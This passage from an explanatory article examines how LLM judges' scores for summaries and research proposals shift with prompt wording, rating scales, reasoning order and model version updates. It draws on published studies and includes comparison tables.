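| With system message | 0.473 | 0.552 | 0.414 | 0.007 |

The steps only describe what a rater would do anyway, yet they eliminated the agreement on which systems write the most consistent summaries. The one-sentence system message had nearly the same effect.

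This result is odd because a judge normally ranks systems more accurately than it ranks single summaries. The new prompts may have introduced an error that repeatedly favoured the same systems, or the scores may have been extracted incorrectly from the replies. Gao and colleagues report the drop without explaining it, and other edits won't necessarily cause one this large. It shows that the correlation for single summaries can look acceptable even when the ranking of systems has become useless.

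A judge can also react too little to new wording. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), researchers reversed the meaning of the criterion for 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a set of medical questions and answers. The verdict should have reversed too, but it did so in only 16.8% of cases for Gemma and 32.2% for Llama. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, and the researchers checked only a sample by hand, so some may have been faulty. Still, a team that tightens a criterion shouldn't assume that the judge now applies the stricter standard.

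### The rating scale

When a revised prompt changes the rating scale, the new scores are often not the old ones multiplied by a constant. Stureborg and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 64,000 ratings from 1 to 100. Most fell between 70 and 100, with far more 90s and 95s than 92s, and very few were below 60. A middling 3 on a scale from 1 to 5 becomes 60 when multiplied by 20, which is near the bottom of the range these judges used.

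The scale also affected GPT-4's agreement with the SummEval experts. At temperature 0, the average Kendall correlation was 0.339 for a scale from 1 to 5, 0.428 for 1 to 10, and 0.383 for 1 to 100. Fewer ties probably explain much of the gain from 5 to 10 levels. The best scale differed between criteria. The 100-point scale had the highest correlation for coherence (0.463) but the lowest single-reply correlation for fluency (0.308).

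*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports nearly the opposite. Across several tasks, people and models agreed most on a scale from 0 to 5 and least on one from 0 to 10. The two studies measured agreement differently. Stureborg and colleagues compared every scale with the same expert ratings from 1 to 5 and checked only whether the model ranked the summaries in the same order. The newer study also had people score on each scale, and it used the intraclass correlation, which can fall when one rater is harsher than the other, even if their rankings match. A 10-point scale may therefore improve how models rank summaries without bringing their scores closer to people's.

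Sometimes the scale changes by accident. Chiang and Lee found that G-Eval's published fluency prompt uses a scale of 1 to 3, whereas SummEval's experts rated fluency from 1 to 5. The criteria in the prompt also differed from the experts' instructions. These mismatches significantly lowered the correlation with human ratings when the model had to analyse the summary before scoring it, probably because it then followed the written criteria more closely. The average scores are also not comparable, because 3 is the top of one scale and the middle of the other.

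Leiter and Eger (2024), in *PrExMe! Large Scale Prompt Exploration of Open Source LLMs for Machine Translation*, tested rating scales and other prompt choices in a much larger experiment. They combined 24 task descriptions, 10 output formats and 3 general prompt structures into 720 templates, then added further variants. The task descriptions differed mainly in tone, from polite requests to a threat to delete the model's program code. Seven open-weight models, none of them a GPT model, scored summaries and translations with all 720 templates, which took about 6.6 million evaluations.

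In this study, replacing "0 to 100" with "-1 to +1" strongly affected how the judge models ranked by correlation with human ratings, while replacing it with "-100 to 100" barely affected that ranking. Someone choosing a judge might therefore pick a different model after changing only the scale. The result doesn't show that summaries or summarization systems swapped places.

Verbal labels could matter as much as numbers. Leiter and Eger gave the models either the labels "bad", "neutral" and "good" or "catastrophic", "indifferent" and "marvelous", and converted both sets to 1, 3 and 5. Switching between the two sets strongly changed the ranking of the judges. A decent summary can be good without being marvelous, so a judge that applies the labels literally will give fewer 5s with the second set.

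Several choices were fairly stable:

- Each model tended to keep its preference for labels or numbers. Llama 3 70B used labels in 90.2% of its best prompts, compared with 8% for OpenOrca-Platypus2-13B.
- The formats that worked well when the model scored straight away mostly also worked well when it reasoned first. The two rankings of formats had a Kendall correlation of 0.65. The best tone was much less likely to carry over.
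- The median result of a format over many prompts predicted its performance in a new setting better than its best result did.

The last finding is a warning against copying the one prompt that did best in a published test.

The output format also affects how often the code can find a score in the model's reply. Leiter and Eger's code found no score in 12.7% of the replies in the main search and used the average score for that template instead. If a revised format leads to more unreadable replies, more summaries will receive this average, even if the model would otherwise score them as before.

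The best prompt design also depends on the model. In *One Prompt To Rule Them All*, Siledar, Nath and colleagues (2024) scored summaries of product reviews with G-Eval's prompt and with their own template, which works for any criterion. The two prompts performed about equally well on GPT-3.5, but the new template did better on Mistral-7B, a smaller open-weight model. A prompt revision that makes little difference to agreement on one model may therefore matter on another.

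### Reasoning before or after the score

Chiang and Lee kept the criteria the same and changed only the requested reply. Each score was the average of 20 replies from GPT-3.5. The Pearson correlations with SummEval's human ratings were:

| Requested reply | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.344 | 0.328 | 0.361 | 0.353 |
| Free form | 0.460 | 0.476 | 0.477 | 0.324 |
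| Score, then explanation | 0.557 | 0.473 | 0.451 | 0.509 |
| Analysis, then score | 0.635 | 0.537 | 0.479 | 0.444 |

An analysis could help because the model can use what it has written when it chooses a score. The other rows are harder to explain. In free form, most replies contained only a number, just as with "score only", yet three of the four correlations rose by more than 0.1. An explanation that comes after the score can't have influenced it, because the model writes from left to right. Chiang and Lee suggest that a model asked to explain its rating chooses one that is easier to justify. Whatever the reason, asking for an explanation changes the score even if the team never reads it.

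Reasoning also made the judge less sensitive to other edits. When Chiang and Lee put an instruction to act as a human annotator in front of G-Eval's score-only prompt, the correlation for coherence fell from 0.450 to 0.308. When the judge wrote an analysis before the score, the same instruction lowered the correlation only from 0.635 to 0.589.

The best temperature may depend on whether the prompt asks for reasoning before the score. Stureborg and colleagues averaged ten GPT-3.5 replies per summary. Without reasoning, the correlation with expert ratings fell steadily as the temperature rose. With reasoning, it rose sharply up to a temperature of about 0.5 and then levelled off or fell. They suspect that a higher temperature produces more varied arguments, whose errors partly cancel in the average. Chiang and Lee, however, found a higher correlation at a higher temperature for score-only prompts.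 Their correlation for coherence was 0.356 at temperature 0.3 and 0.450 at 1.0. The studies used different versions of GPT-3.5, different scales and different correlation measures, so neither result establishes which temperature is best. A team that adds reasoning and changes the temperature at the same time can't tell which change moved its scores.

### One criterion or several per call

Scoring coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance in one reply is cheaper than sending the article four times, but the model then generates the later scores with the earlier ones in its context. When GPT-4 rated all four criteria together, its coherence and consistency scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for the human ratings. GPT-4 almost never rated a summary as accurate but badly organized, as people often did, so its consistency score added hardly any information to its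 coherence score.

Even the order of the criteria had some effect. Stureborg and colleagues tried coherence in each of the four positions in a GPT-3.5 prompt. The Kendall correlation between its coherence scores and the experts' was 0.400 in first place, 0.391 in second, 0.359 in third and 0.368 in fourth. These differences are modest, but they come from an edit that looks harmless. Adding a fifth criterion at the top of an existing prompt could similarly change the other four scores, which is a good reason to use a separate call for each criterion if the budget allows.

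### Are current models less sensitive?

Much of this evidence comes from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested newer judges by turning the scale upside down. Normally 5 meant excellent and 1 meant very poor, while in the reversed prompt 1 meant excellent. They converted the reversed scores with the formula 6 − score, so a summary with a 4 under the normal prompt should get a 2 under the reversed one. To separate the effect from noise, they also ran the normal prompt twice. All the judges used temperature 0. For SummEval, the results included:

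| Judge | Same score in a second run | Same score after reversal | Kendall correlation between system rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 0.820 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79.6% | 75.5% | 0.843 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 0.837 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 0.963 |

Reversing the scale changed GPT-4o-mini's scores more often than a rerun did, by about 25 percentage points. The gap was only about 4 points for GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 also had a smaller gap than GPT-4o-mini on the four other benchmarks, and GPT-5-mini had a smaller gap on three of them. On this measure, sensitivity has fallen considerably in the GPT models, but newer models are not always robust. Gemma 4, Google's 2026 open-weight model, had a gap of 17 points even though it was the most repeatable judge in the table.

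How much a judge's scores for single summaries change is a poor guide to how much its ranking of systems will change. The rankings were about as unstable for GPT-5.4 as for GPT-4o-mini, and a Kendall correlation of 0.837 means that roughly 8% of the pairs of systems changed order. Not all of this is due to the reversed scale, because rerunning GPT-5.4 would also swap some systems with similar scores. Gemma 4's ranking was the most stable even though many of its individual scores changed, so those changes must have largely cancelled out or affected all systems about equally.

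Few teams will reverse their scale, and the evidence on ordinary rewording is less encouraging. Subasic and colleagues found that the newer open-weight models Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B had an average kappa between wordings of 0.47 and 0.44, hardly better than GPT-4o's 0.42. They argue that the problem persists in newer GPT models too, because GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 agreed poorly on summaries, with a kappa of 0.25. But that figure compares two models, and it could be just as low if each model gave identical scores under all five wordings.

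Averaging over several prompts makes the result depend less on any one of them. Kim and colleagues averaged the normal and reversed scores, which raised the correlation with human ratings of single texts in 13 of 14 cases, though usually by no more than 0.02. Subasic and colleagues averaged over five wordings and reached correlations of 0.54 to 0.55 on three datasets, compared with 0.44 to 0.49 for the best single wording. Some of that gain may come simply from judging each text five times.

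Another approach is to fix the interpretation of the criteria in advance. The method in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) turns the rubric into a locked scoring specification, then adjusts the distribution of the scores. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the method's agreement with human scores stayed relatively stable when the researchers reordered or reworded the rubric. Agreement tended to shift more for methods that used the rubric directly.

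### Why a better prompt still breaks the series

Suppose a team revises its scoring prompt because the judge rates weak summaries too high. The team has used both the old and new prompts to score five summaries from the January system.

| Summary | Experts | Old prompt | Revised prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| D | 2 | 4 | 2 | −2 |
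| E | 1 | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| Average | 3.0 | 4.4 | 2.6 | −1.8 |
| Spearman with experts | | 0.58 | 0.97 | |

The revised prompt is much better, but the old system averages only 2.6 with it, down from 4.4 with the original prompt in January. If a new system averages 3.2 with the revised prompt in June, a chart that continues from January's 4.4 shows a steep decline, even though the new system scores higher than the old one with the same prompt.

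Adding 1.8 points to every new score doesn't make the new scores comparable with the old ones. It would turn A's 4 into 5.8, which is off the old scale, and E's 1 into 2.8, although the old prompt gave E a 4. A revision that improves the correlation can't change every score by the same amount. This one lowered the weak summaries most, because the old prompt had overrated them. A system would therefore lose about one point if it writes mostly good summaries, and three if it writes mostly bad ones.

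*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats a prompt as unchanged in its tests if the only edits are typos, extra line breaks or synonyms, which a reliable judge should tolerate. It says that reordering the rubric or rewriting whole sentences creates "a new measurement instrument" that needs its own reliability test. The results for paraphrases suggest some caution even when changing synonyms if the systems being compared are close.

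After editing the prompt, the team can still run the old judge as long as the model stays the same, which it can't do after a provider updates the model. Before switching, the team can score the same summaries with both prompts to see how much of the difference between the January and June scores comes from the edit.

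## Do the same summaries get the same scores from an updated model?

An updated model usually gives the same summaries different scores. Even with the same prompt, the average can move by as little as a tenth of a point or as much as almost two points on a scale from 1 to 5. Most of the evidence compares models that differ in size or product tier as well as age, so it shows the effect of replacing a model, and only roughly the effect of a minor update.

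### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4

Liu and colleagues ran G-Eval with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023. On SummEval, the average Spearman correlation with the experts' scores was 0.401 for GPT-3.5 and 0.514 for GPT-4, and GPT-4 did better on all four criteria. On QAGS, a set of news summaries that people had checked for factual errors, the correlation rose from 0.516 to 0.685 for CNN/DailyMail articles and from 0.406 to 0.537 for XSum articles. For replies in conversations, the correlation hardly changed (0.585 and 0.588).

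The two judges also differed in their sampling settings. GPT-3.5's token probabilities were exact and taken at temperature 0, while GPT-4's were estimated from repeated replies at temperature 1. The SummEval gap is larger without the probability weighting (0.346 for GPT-3.5 and 0.502 for GPT-4), so the model probably accounts for most of the gap. But these correlations don't show whether GPT-4 gave higher or lower scores than GPT-3.5.

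Shen, Cheng and colleagues published average scores as well, in *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization*. They used the March 2023 snapshots of ChatGPT's model and GPT-4, both at temperature 0 and with the same prompt, which asked for a one-sentence reason and then a score from 1 to 5. The texts were SummEval summaries, 100 from each of 12 systems. ChatGPT also scored them with a multiple-choice prompt, in which each letter from A to E stood for a described level of quality. The averages over all 1,200 summaries were:

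| Criterion | Experts | ChatGPT, reason then score | ChatGPT, multiple choice | GPT-4, reason then score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 3.35 | 2.52 | 3.68 | 4.35 |
| Consistency | 4.55 | 4.06 | 4.59 | 4.68 |
| Fluency | 4.61 | 2.59 | 3.66 | 4.29 |
| Relevance | 3.72 | 3.68 | 4.29 | 4.65 |

With the same prompt, GPT-4's average scores were higher than ChatGPT's by 1.83 points for coherence, 1.70 for fluency, 0.97 for relevance and 0.62 for consistency. This brought some averages closer to the experts' and moved others further away. ChatGPT's fluency average was two points below the experts', and GPT-4 reduced that gap to 0.32. ChatGPT's relevance average almost matched the experts', and GPT-4's was nearly a point too high. Both models' relevance scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.448 with the experts' ratings, so checking only the correlation would not have revealed the change.

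Switching ChatGPT to a multiple-choice prompt raised its average scores by 0.53 to 1.16 points, which is 63% to 85% of the increase from switching the model to GPT-4.

A newer model can give lower scores than an older one. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), GPT-5 gave every research paper a lower correctness score than GPT-4o did. For the finance papers, the average difference was 1.74 points.

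GPT-4's scores were so high that they left little room at the top of the scale. It gave BART's summaries an average of 4.92 for coherence, while the experts gave them 4.18. If GPT-4 scored in whole points, at most eight of BART's 100 summaries got less than a 5. In the most extreme case, GPT-4 gave all 100 summaries from Unified-ext-abs a 5 for consistency. The experts also rated those summaries the highest of the 12 systems, at 4.96 on average, but identical scores can't help anyone find the few summaries that do contain errors.

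The systems' ranking on coherence hardly changed despite the large increase, with a Spearman correlation of 0.98 between their averages from the two models. The correlation is only 0.74 for consistency, where the average rose least. GPT-4 scored eight of the 12 systems between 4.89 and 5.00 on consistency, so their order depended on differences of a few hundredths of a point.

The increase also differed between systems. Coherence scores rose by 0.99 points for GPT-2 and by 2.61 for Fast-abs-rl. The experts had rated Fast-abs-rl's summaries the second least coherent, at 2.38, and GPT-4 gave them 4.41.

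### Less reliable for better summaries

Shen and colleagues also checked whether the judges were equally reliable for every system. For each of the 12 systems, they correlated each judge's scores for its 100 summaries with the experts' scores. For ChatGPT's consistency scores, the correlation ranged from −0.09 for T5, one of the best systems, to 0.53 for GPT-2, one of the worst. They then correlated these 12 values with the systems' average expert ratings. A result near 0 means the judge is about as reliable for good systems as for bad ones, and a negative result means it is less reliable for good ones.

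| Judge | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | −0.04 | −0.81 | −0.75 | −0.56 |
| GPT-4 | −0.53 | −0.60 | −0.84 | −0.96 |

The newer model did better only on consistency, and that value excludes Unified-ext-abs, whose scores were all the same, which makes the correlation undefined. On relevance, GPT-4's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.48 to 0.51 for the three weakest systems, but at 0.14 for BART and 0.01 for Pegasus, the two best.

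Some of this decline is a statistical side effect. If the experts give 95 of a system's 100 summaries a score of 5, the correlation depends almost entirely on the other five summaries, and even a careful judge can have a low correlation. Twelve systems is also a small sample for this analysis. Still, as a team's summaries improve, it will increasingly need its judge to separate good summaries from very good ones, which is where both models did worst.

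Both models sometimes lowered a score for reasons unrelated to the criterion. One GPT-4 reply gave a summary a 1 for fluency because the summary was a single sentence with too little information. Another, about the Merson and Townsend article, gave a 3 for coherence partly because of a factual error. When ChatGPT scored consistency, Shen and colleagues found irrelevant reasons in 42% of its replies about the weakest system and 10% of those about T5. ChatGPT may therefore have been harsher on weak systems partly because it counted the same flaw under several criteria.

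### Changing the model and the prompt separately

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) used newer models to test the effects of changing the judge model and changing the prompt on the same 1,498 summaries of Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro first scored the summaries from 0 to 4 for overall quality, accuracy, coverage of the important content, and coherence. Gemini 3.5 Flash then scored them with the same prompt. In a separate test, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored them again with a stricter prompt, which reserved the top score for flawless summaries and required the lower score when the judge was in doubt.

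Li collected the scores to test a method of monitoring judges and converted them to a 0-to-1 scale, where one step on the original scale equals 0.25. In the table, "Same score" is the share of summaries whose score did not change.

| Criterion | Average change, new model | Average change, stricter prompt | Correlation, new model | Correlation, stricter prompt | Same score, new model | Same score, stricter prompt |
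|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | +0.048 | −0.230 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 69.7% | 26.2% |
| Accuracy | +0.031 | −0.097 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 84.4% | 65.7% |
| Coverage | +0.071 | −0.193 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 65.6% | 31.9% |
| Coherence | +0.037 | −0.134 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 78.6% | 51.0% |

On a scale from 1 to 5, which also has four steps, the new model would raise scores by 0.12 to 0.28 points and the stricter prompt would lower them by 0.39 to 0.92. The increases are small compared with the jump from ChatGPT to GPT-4. But the SummEval experts' coherence ratings for BART and T5 differ by only 0.18, so even an increase of this size could look like a real difference between two good systems.

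With the stricter prompt, only about a quarter of the overall scores stayed the same, yet the correlation was 0.84. This is possible because lowering every score by the same amount doesn't change the correlation. Suppose six summaries score 4, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 1 with the old prompt and 3, 3, 2, 3, 1 and 0 with the stricter one. Only the fourth summary keeps its score, so exact agreement is 17%. But the other five each drop by one point, which leaves the ranking almost unchanged, and the correlation is 0.95.

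In Li's data, the drop varied across summaries. About 74% of the overall scores changed, and the average fell by 0.230. If no score had fallen by more than one step (0.25), the average could have fallen by at most 0.74 × 0.25 = 0.185, so some summaries must have lost two steps or more.

A higher share of unchanged scores can also come with a lower correlation. With the new model, more summaries kept their coherence score (78.6%) than their overall score (69.7%), but the correlation for coherence was lower. Li notes that people rated nearly all of these summaries as highly coherent. If a judge does the same, most scores match because most summaries get the same high score, and the correlation again depends on the few that score lower.

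Each judge scored each summary once, so the data don't show how many scores would have changed if Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored the summaries again with the same prompt. Random variation could explain part of the 30% of overall scores that changed with the new model. It is unlikely to explain the higher averages, because random changes lower scores about as often as they raise them. If every changed score moved by one step, about 25% of the overall scores rose and 6% fell. Under the same assumption, the standard error of the average change (its likely error from chance) is about 0.003, far below the observed change of 0.048.

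It is less certain how far the result applies to ordinary updates. Li calls the change of model a silent version bump, but it is described in an appendix to the paper as a switch to a smaller model. Pro and Flash are different product tiers, and Flash is faster and cheaper. The higher scores may come from the newer version, the smaller model or both. Switching to a cheaper judge involves this same kind of change, but a team that stays with Pro may see its scores change differently.

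Li repeated both tests on 1,498 chat answers from the HelpSteer2 dataset. The new model raised the averages for four of the five criteria by 0.022 to 0.072, similar to the increases for summaries, but lowered the average for correctness by 0.008. The stricter prompt lowered four averages by 0.043 to 0.152, less than for most of the summary criteria. Li suggests the drops were smaller because summaries have more flaws to penalize, which is plausible but untested. The average for verbosity rose by 0.025. Extra detail can be a merit or a fault, so a judge has no obvious way to score it more strictly.

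The prompt mattered more than the model for these summaries, but the reverse was true in Shen and colleagues' results. Neither result is a general rule. Li wrote the second prompt to be harsh, and a routine edit would probably have had less effect. GPT-4 also differed from ChatGPT much more than a typical update differs from its predecessor.

### Repeating G-Eval with other models

Herserant and Guigue repeated the G-Eval test on SummEval with two open-weight models, Google's Gemma 3 27B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B. Neither is an update of GPT-4, but the test shows how closely a published result can be reproduced with a different model. The table compares the Spearman correlations for these two models with those Liu and colleagues published for GPT-4.

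| Criterion | GPT-4, published | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.582 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Consistency | 0.507 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Fluency | 0.506 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Relevance | 0.547 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

G-Eval did about as well with Gemma 3 as with GPT-4 on coherence and relevance, and better on consistency. With Qwen 2.5, it did worse than with GPT-4 on every criterion, and apart from fluency, the drop was clearest on coherence. With both Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, the correlation for fluency disappeared.

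Herserant and Guigue report a smaller drop for fluency because they compare their results with a published value of 0.44 instead of G-Eval's actual 0.506. Against 0.506, the drop is about 0.52 for Gemma 3 and 0.58 for Qwen 2.5. They probably copied the reference values for UniEval, an older metric that doesn't use a GPT model, into the wrong column. The four reference values implied by their table (0.57, 0.44, 0.44 and 0.42) match both the results that Liu and colleagues list for UniEval and the references in Herserant and Guigue's own UniEval column.

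Other things besides the model changed from the original test. Herserant and Guigue ran both models on their own computer through the program Ollama, with its default sampling settings, which for Gemma 3 were a temperature of 1 and a restriction to the 64 most probable tokens at each step. The models may also have been compressed, since the graphics card had 48 GB of memory and, at the usual 16 bits per parameter, Gemma 3 27B needs about 54 GB and Qwen 2.5 72B about 144 GB. Herserant and Guigue list modified prompts and different software versions among the possible causes of such discrepancies.

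Oddly, two unrelated models failed on fluency but did reasonably well on the other criteria. This could point to a problem with the fluency prompt or the code that reads its scores, though the 1-to-3 scale in G-Eval's published fluency prompt is unlikely to bring the correlation down to zero by itself. Both models may also have given nearly every summary the same fluency score, leaving mostly noise in the differences. A correlation can't distinguish between these explanations, but comparing the distributions of the fluency scores would help. The result therefore shows that G-Eval's published accuracy may not carry over to another setup, not that Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 are unable to judge fluency.

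### Recent GPT versions

*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) measured how well GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 agreed with experts on the coherence, consistency and relevance of the same SummEval summaries. Because the comparison is of agreement with experts, it doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 gives higher or lower scores than GPT-4o.

The results depended on how the judge produced its score. With G-Eval, agreement with the experts went up and down from one version to the next, but with a second method it improved steadily. In the second method, the model has to argue both that a summary meets the criterion and that it doesn't, then decide and give its confidence from 0 to 100. The prompt also includes a warning that the model has been overconfident in the past. A team that tested only G-Eval could therefore conclude that newer GPT models are no better at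 judging summaries, even though they clearly improved with the other prompt.

A prompt developed for one generation of models may also work badly with another. Hsiao tested the warning and the two-sided argument on nine sets of factual-accuracy tasks, including one of news summaries. The newer models stayed as accurate with these additions to the prompt, but the older ones became significantly less accurate. A team that keeps its old prompt when it updates its model avoids one source of change, but may miss most of the newer model's advantage.

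An update can make the old scoring method impossible. G-Eval's weighted score needs token probabilities, and Hsiao reports that Google's Gemini models stopped supplying them between versions 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro. A team that relied on these probabilities would have to estimate them from repeated replies or calculate scores differently. Either way, the old and new judges would differ in scoring method as well as in model.

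*Training-Free Character-Length Control in Summarization with Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used GPT-5-mini as its main judge and the older GPT-4o-mini to score the same summaries for comparison. The prompt asked for relevance, consistency, coherence and fluency scores in a single reply. This comparison helps check whether a conclusion depends on the judge, but both models are small, and the differences between them may not apply to the full-size versions.

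A new prompt can make scores from different years incomparable even when the judge is still GPT-4. AutoMin, a recurring competition for software that writes meeting minutes, is an example. In the 2023 edition, GPT-4 and human raters agreed on the better of two systems less than two thirds of the time, and often not much more than half. For 2025, Shinde, Besacier and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third Automatic Minuting (AutoMin) Challenge*, kept GPT-4 as the judge but wrote a new prompt, which they used to score both the 2023 submissions and the new ones. The prompt required GPT-4 to list the main facts in the minutes, find evidence for each in the transcript, and justify its score for each criterion.

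The new prompt also told the model to look again at its lowest score and check whether it could reasonably be higher. This check can only raise scores, so it could be the reason if the same minutes scored better in 2025 than in 2023. Rescoring the old minutes puts all the systems on the same scale for 2025, but it doesn't make the new scores comparable with those published in 2023.

A cleaner test would keep the prompt and settings fixed, use adjacent versions from the same product tier, and run each version more than once. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) comes closer by comparing adjacent versions within three model families, although the texts being scored are research proposals rather than summaries.

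## Does an updated judge shift every score equally or reorder the texts?

An update usually shifts scores overall and also reorders some texts, and the balance between the two varies from one update to the next. The most detailed evidence is in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, in which Guijia Zhang and Harry Yang had old and new versions of several judges score the same research proposals. One update mainly moved the average, another changed which proposals scored well, and after a third, the judge gave almost every proposal the same score.

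### Offset, weights and slope

Zhang and Yang describe a judge with a simple model. The judge assesses a text on several criteria, multiplies each assessment by a weight, adds up the results and an offset, and converts the total into a score. With two criteria, the formula is:

score = g(w₁ × soundness + w₂ × novelty + b)

Here w₁ and w₂ are the weights, b is the offset, and g is a function that always rises with the total. The slope of g determines how far apart two texts with different totals end up on the rating scale.

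In this invented example, the old judge weights each criterion at 0.5, adds no offset, and reports the total as the score. Each of the last three columns changes one part of the formula.

| Proposal | Soundness | Novelty | Old judge | Offset −1 | Weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Slope 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 6.15 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 6.05 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 5.95 |
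| D | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.85 |
| Average | | | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.0 |

The lower offset takes one point off every score. If g is curved, perhaps because it flattens near the top of the scale, the scores don't all fall by the same amount, but their order stays the same. The new weights make B and C swap places while the average stays at 5.5. The flatter slope preserves the order but brings the scores closer together, so a judge that answers in whole numbers would give all four proposals a 6.

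Zhang and Yang prove that new weights are guaranteed to preserve the order only if they are a positive multiple of the old ones, for example if every weight doubles. Otherwise, in a sufficiently varied set of texts, some pair must change places. B scores 2 points lower than C on soundness and 4 points higher on novelty, which puts it 1 point ahead of C under the old weights but 0.8 behind under the new ones. Reweighting also limits how well any formula can correct old scores, because texts that tied under the old judge can score differently under the new one. A proposal with 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty would have tied with B at 6.0, but the new judge would give it 7.2 and B only 4.8.

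Researchers see only the judge's scores, not how it assessed a text on each criterion or how much weight it gave each one. Experiments can therefore show whether an update shifted every score equally or reordered the texts, but not which criterion gained or lost weight.

### Three updates and 348 proposals

Zhang and Yang tested three updates of open-weight models: Qwen 3.5 to 3.6, Gemma 3 to 4, and Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2. Qwen and Mistral stayed the same size, while Gemma grew from 27 to 31 billion parameters. They pinned exact copies of the weights and used a temperature of 0.6. They also preregistered the study, fixing the prompts, measurements and analysis code for each stage before collecting that stage's scores.

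The 348 proposals came from machine-learning conference submissions, so reviewers' soundness scores and lists of flaws were available for comparison. Forty-eight proposals formed an anchor set, a fixed collection of texts to score again whenever the judge may have changed. It contained 12 clean proposals, 12 with known flaws and 24 ordinary ones. The other 300 formed a wider pool, and the Qwen and Gemma comparisons used 220 of them.

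| Update | Average change, anchor set | Average change, wider pool | Gap between clean and flawed proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 SD more lenient | 0.33 SD more lenient | 1.88 to 3.17 |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 SD stricter | 0.11 SD stricter | 1.00 to 3.92 |
| Mistral 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 SD more lenient | 0.45 SD more lenient | 0.73 to 0.24 |

SD is the standard deviation of the two versions' scores. The last column is the difference between the average scores of clean and flawed proposals, divided by the typical spread within the two groups. A larger number means the judge separates them better. Gemma's change on the wider pool could be chance, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 SD more lenient to 0.26 SD stricter.

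Zhang and Yang tested whether the order changed by comparing the old and new versions' rankings with Kendall's correlation. They also calculated turnover, the share of the top 30% of proposals that changed. Rerunning the same judge also changes some proposals' ranks, so they had each version score the pool twice.

| Update | Old version, two runs | New version, two runs | Old against new |
|---|---|---|---|
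| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.70 (24% turnover) | 0.68 (29%) | 0.61 (37%) |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.70 (24%) | 0.82 (11%) | 0.51 (39%) |
| Mistral 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.34 (38%) | 0.76 (3%) | 0.18 (59%) |

In all three cases, the two versions of the judge agreed less with each other than either did with itself on a rerun. The difference is small for Qwen, and most of its 37% turnover would have occurred without the update. Gemma's update changed the ranking much more than a rerun did.

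The size of the extra turnover is uncertain. Subtracting the average turnover between two runs of the same version from the turnover between the old and new versions gives about 11 percentage points for Qwen, 22 for Gemma and 39 for Mistral. Zhang and Yang report 12, 35 and 14 points, which implies old-against-new turnover of about 38%, 52% and 34%. Ties probably explain the difference for Mistral. When nearly all proposals have the same score, the rule for breaking ties decides which of them are in the top 30%, and a random choice would produce a turnover of 70%. In both sets of figures, every update changed the selection by more than noise, but the largest change is Mistral's in the first set and Gemma's in the second.

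Individual proposals' scores moved much more than the averages suggest. Qwen's average rose by roughly half a point, but the changes in single scores had a standard deviation of 1.14 points. Most of that spread was noise, since the changes measured in two separate passes had a correlation of only 0.25. For Gemma the correlation was 0.81, so a proposal that lost points in the first pass usually lost them in the second too. Qwen's update is therefore close to a uniform shift with a lot of noise, while Gemma's does reorder the proposals.

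Gemma's average score changed little because large changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. Compared with Gemma 3, Gemma 4 scored the third of proposals that reviewers had rated lowest 0.80 SD lower, the middle third 0.20 SD higher and the best third 0.43 SD higher. Stretching the scores over a wider range could produce this pattern without changing the order, and Gemma 3 had used a narrow range, giving every anchor proposal between 6 and 8. But a straight-line formula fitted to the whole pool, which would capture such a stretch, explained less than 8% of the variation in the changes.

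A reordering can be an improvement. Gemma 4's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness ratings, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges, including Gemma 3. Style doesn't seem to explain Gemma 4's preferences. Zhang and Yang made two edited versions of the 24 proposals with the most unusual score changes. One was about 30% shorter but kept every technical claim, and the other removed the hedging and rhetoric. Neither edit noticeably changed the difference between Gemma 3's and Gemma 4's scores.

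### Why Mistral 3.2 gave almost every proposal the same score

Mistral 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals in the wider pool the same score. It had almost stopped distinguishing between proposals, so its higher average is weak evidence of leniency.

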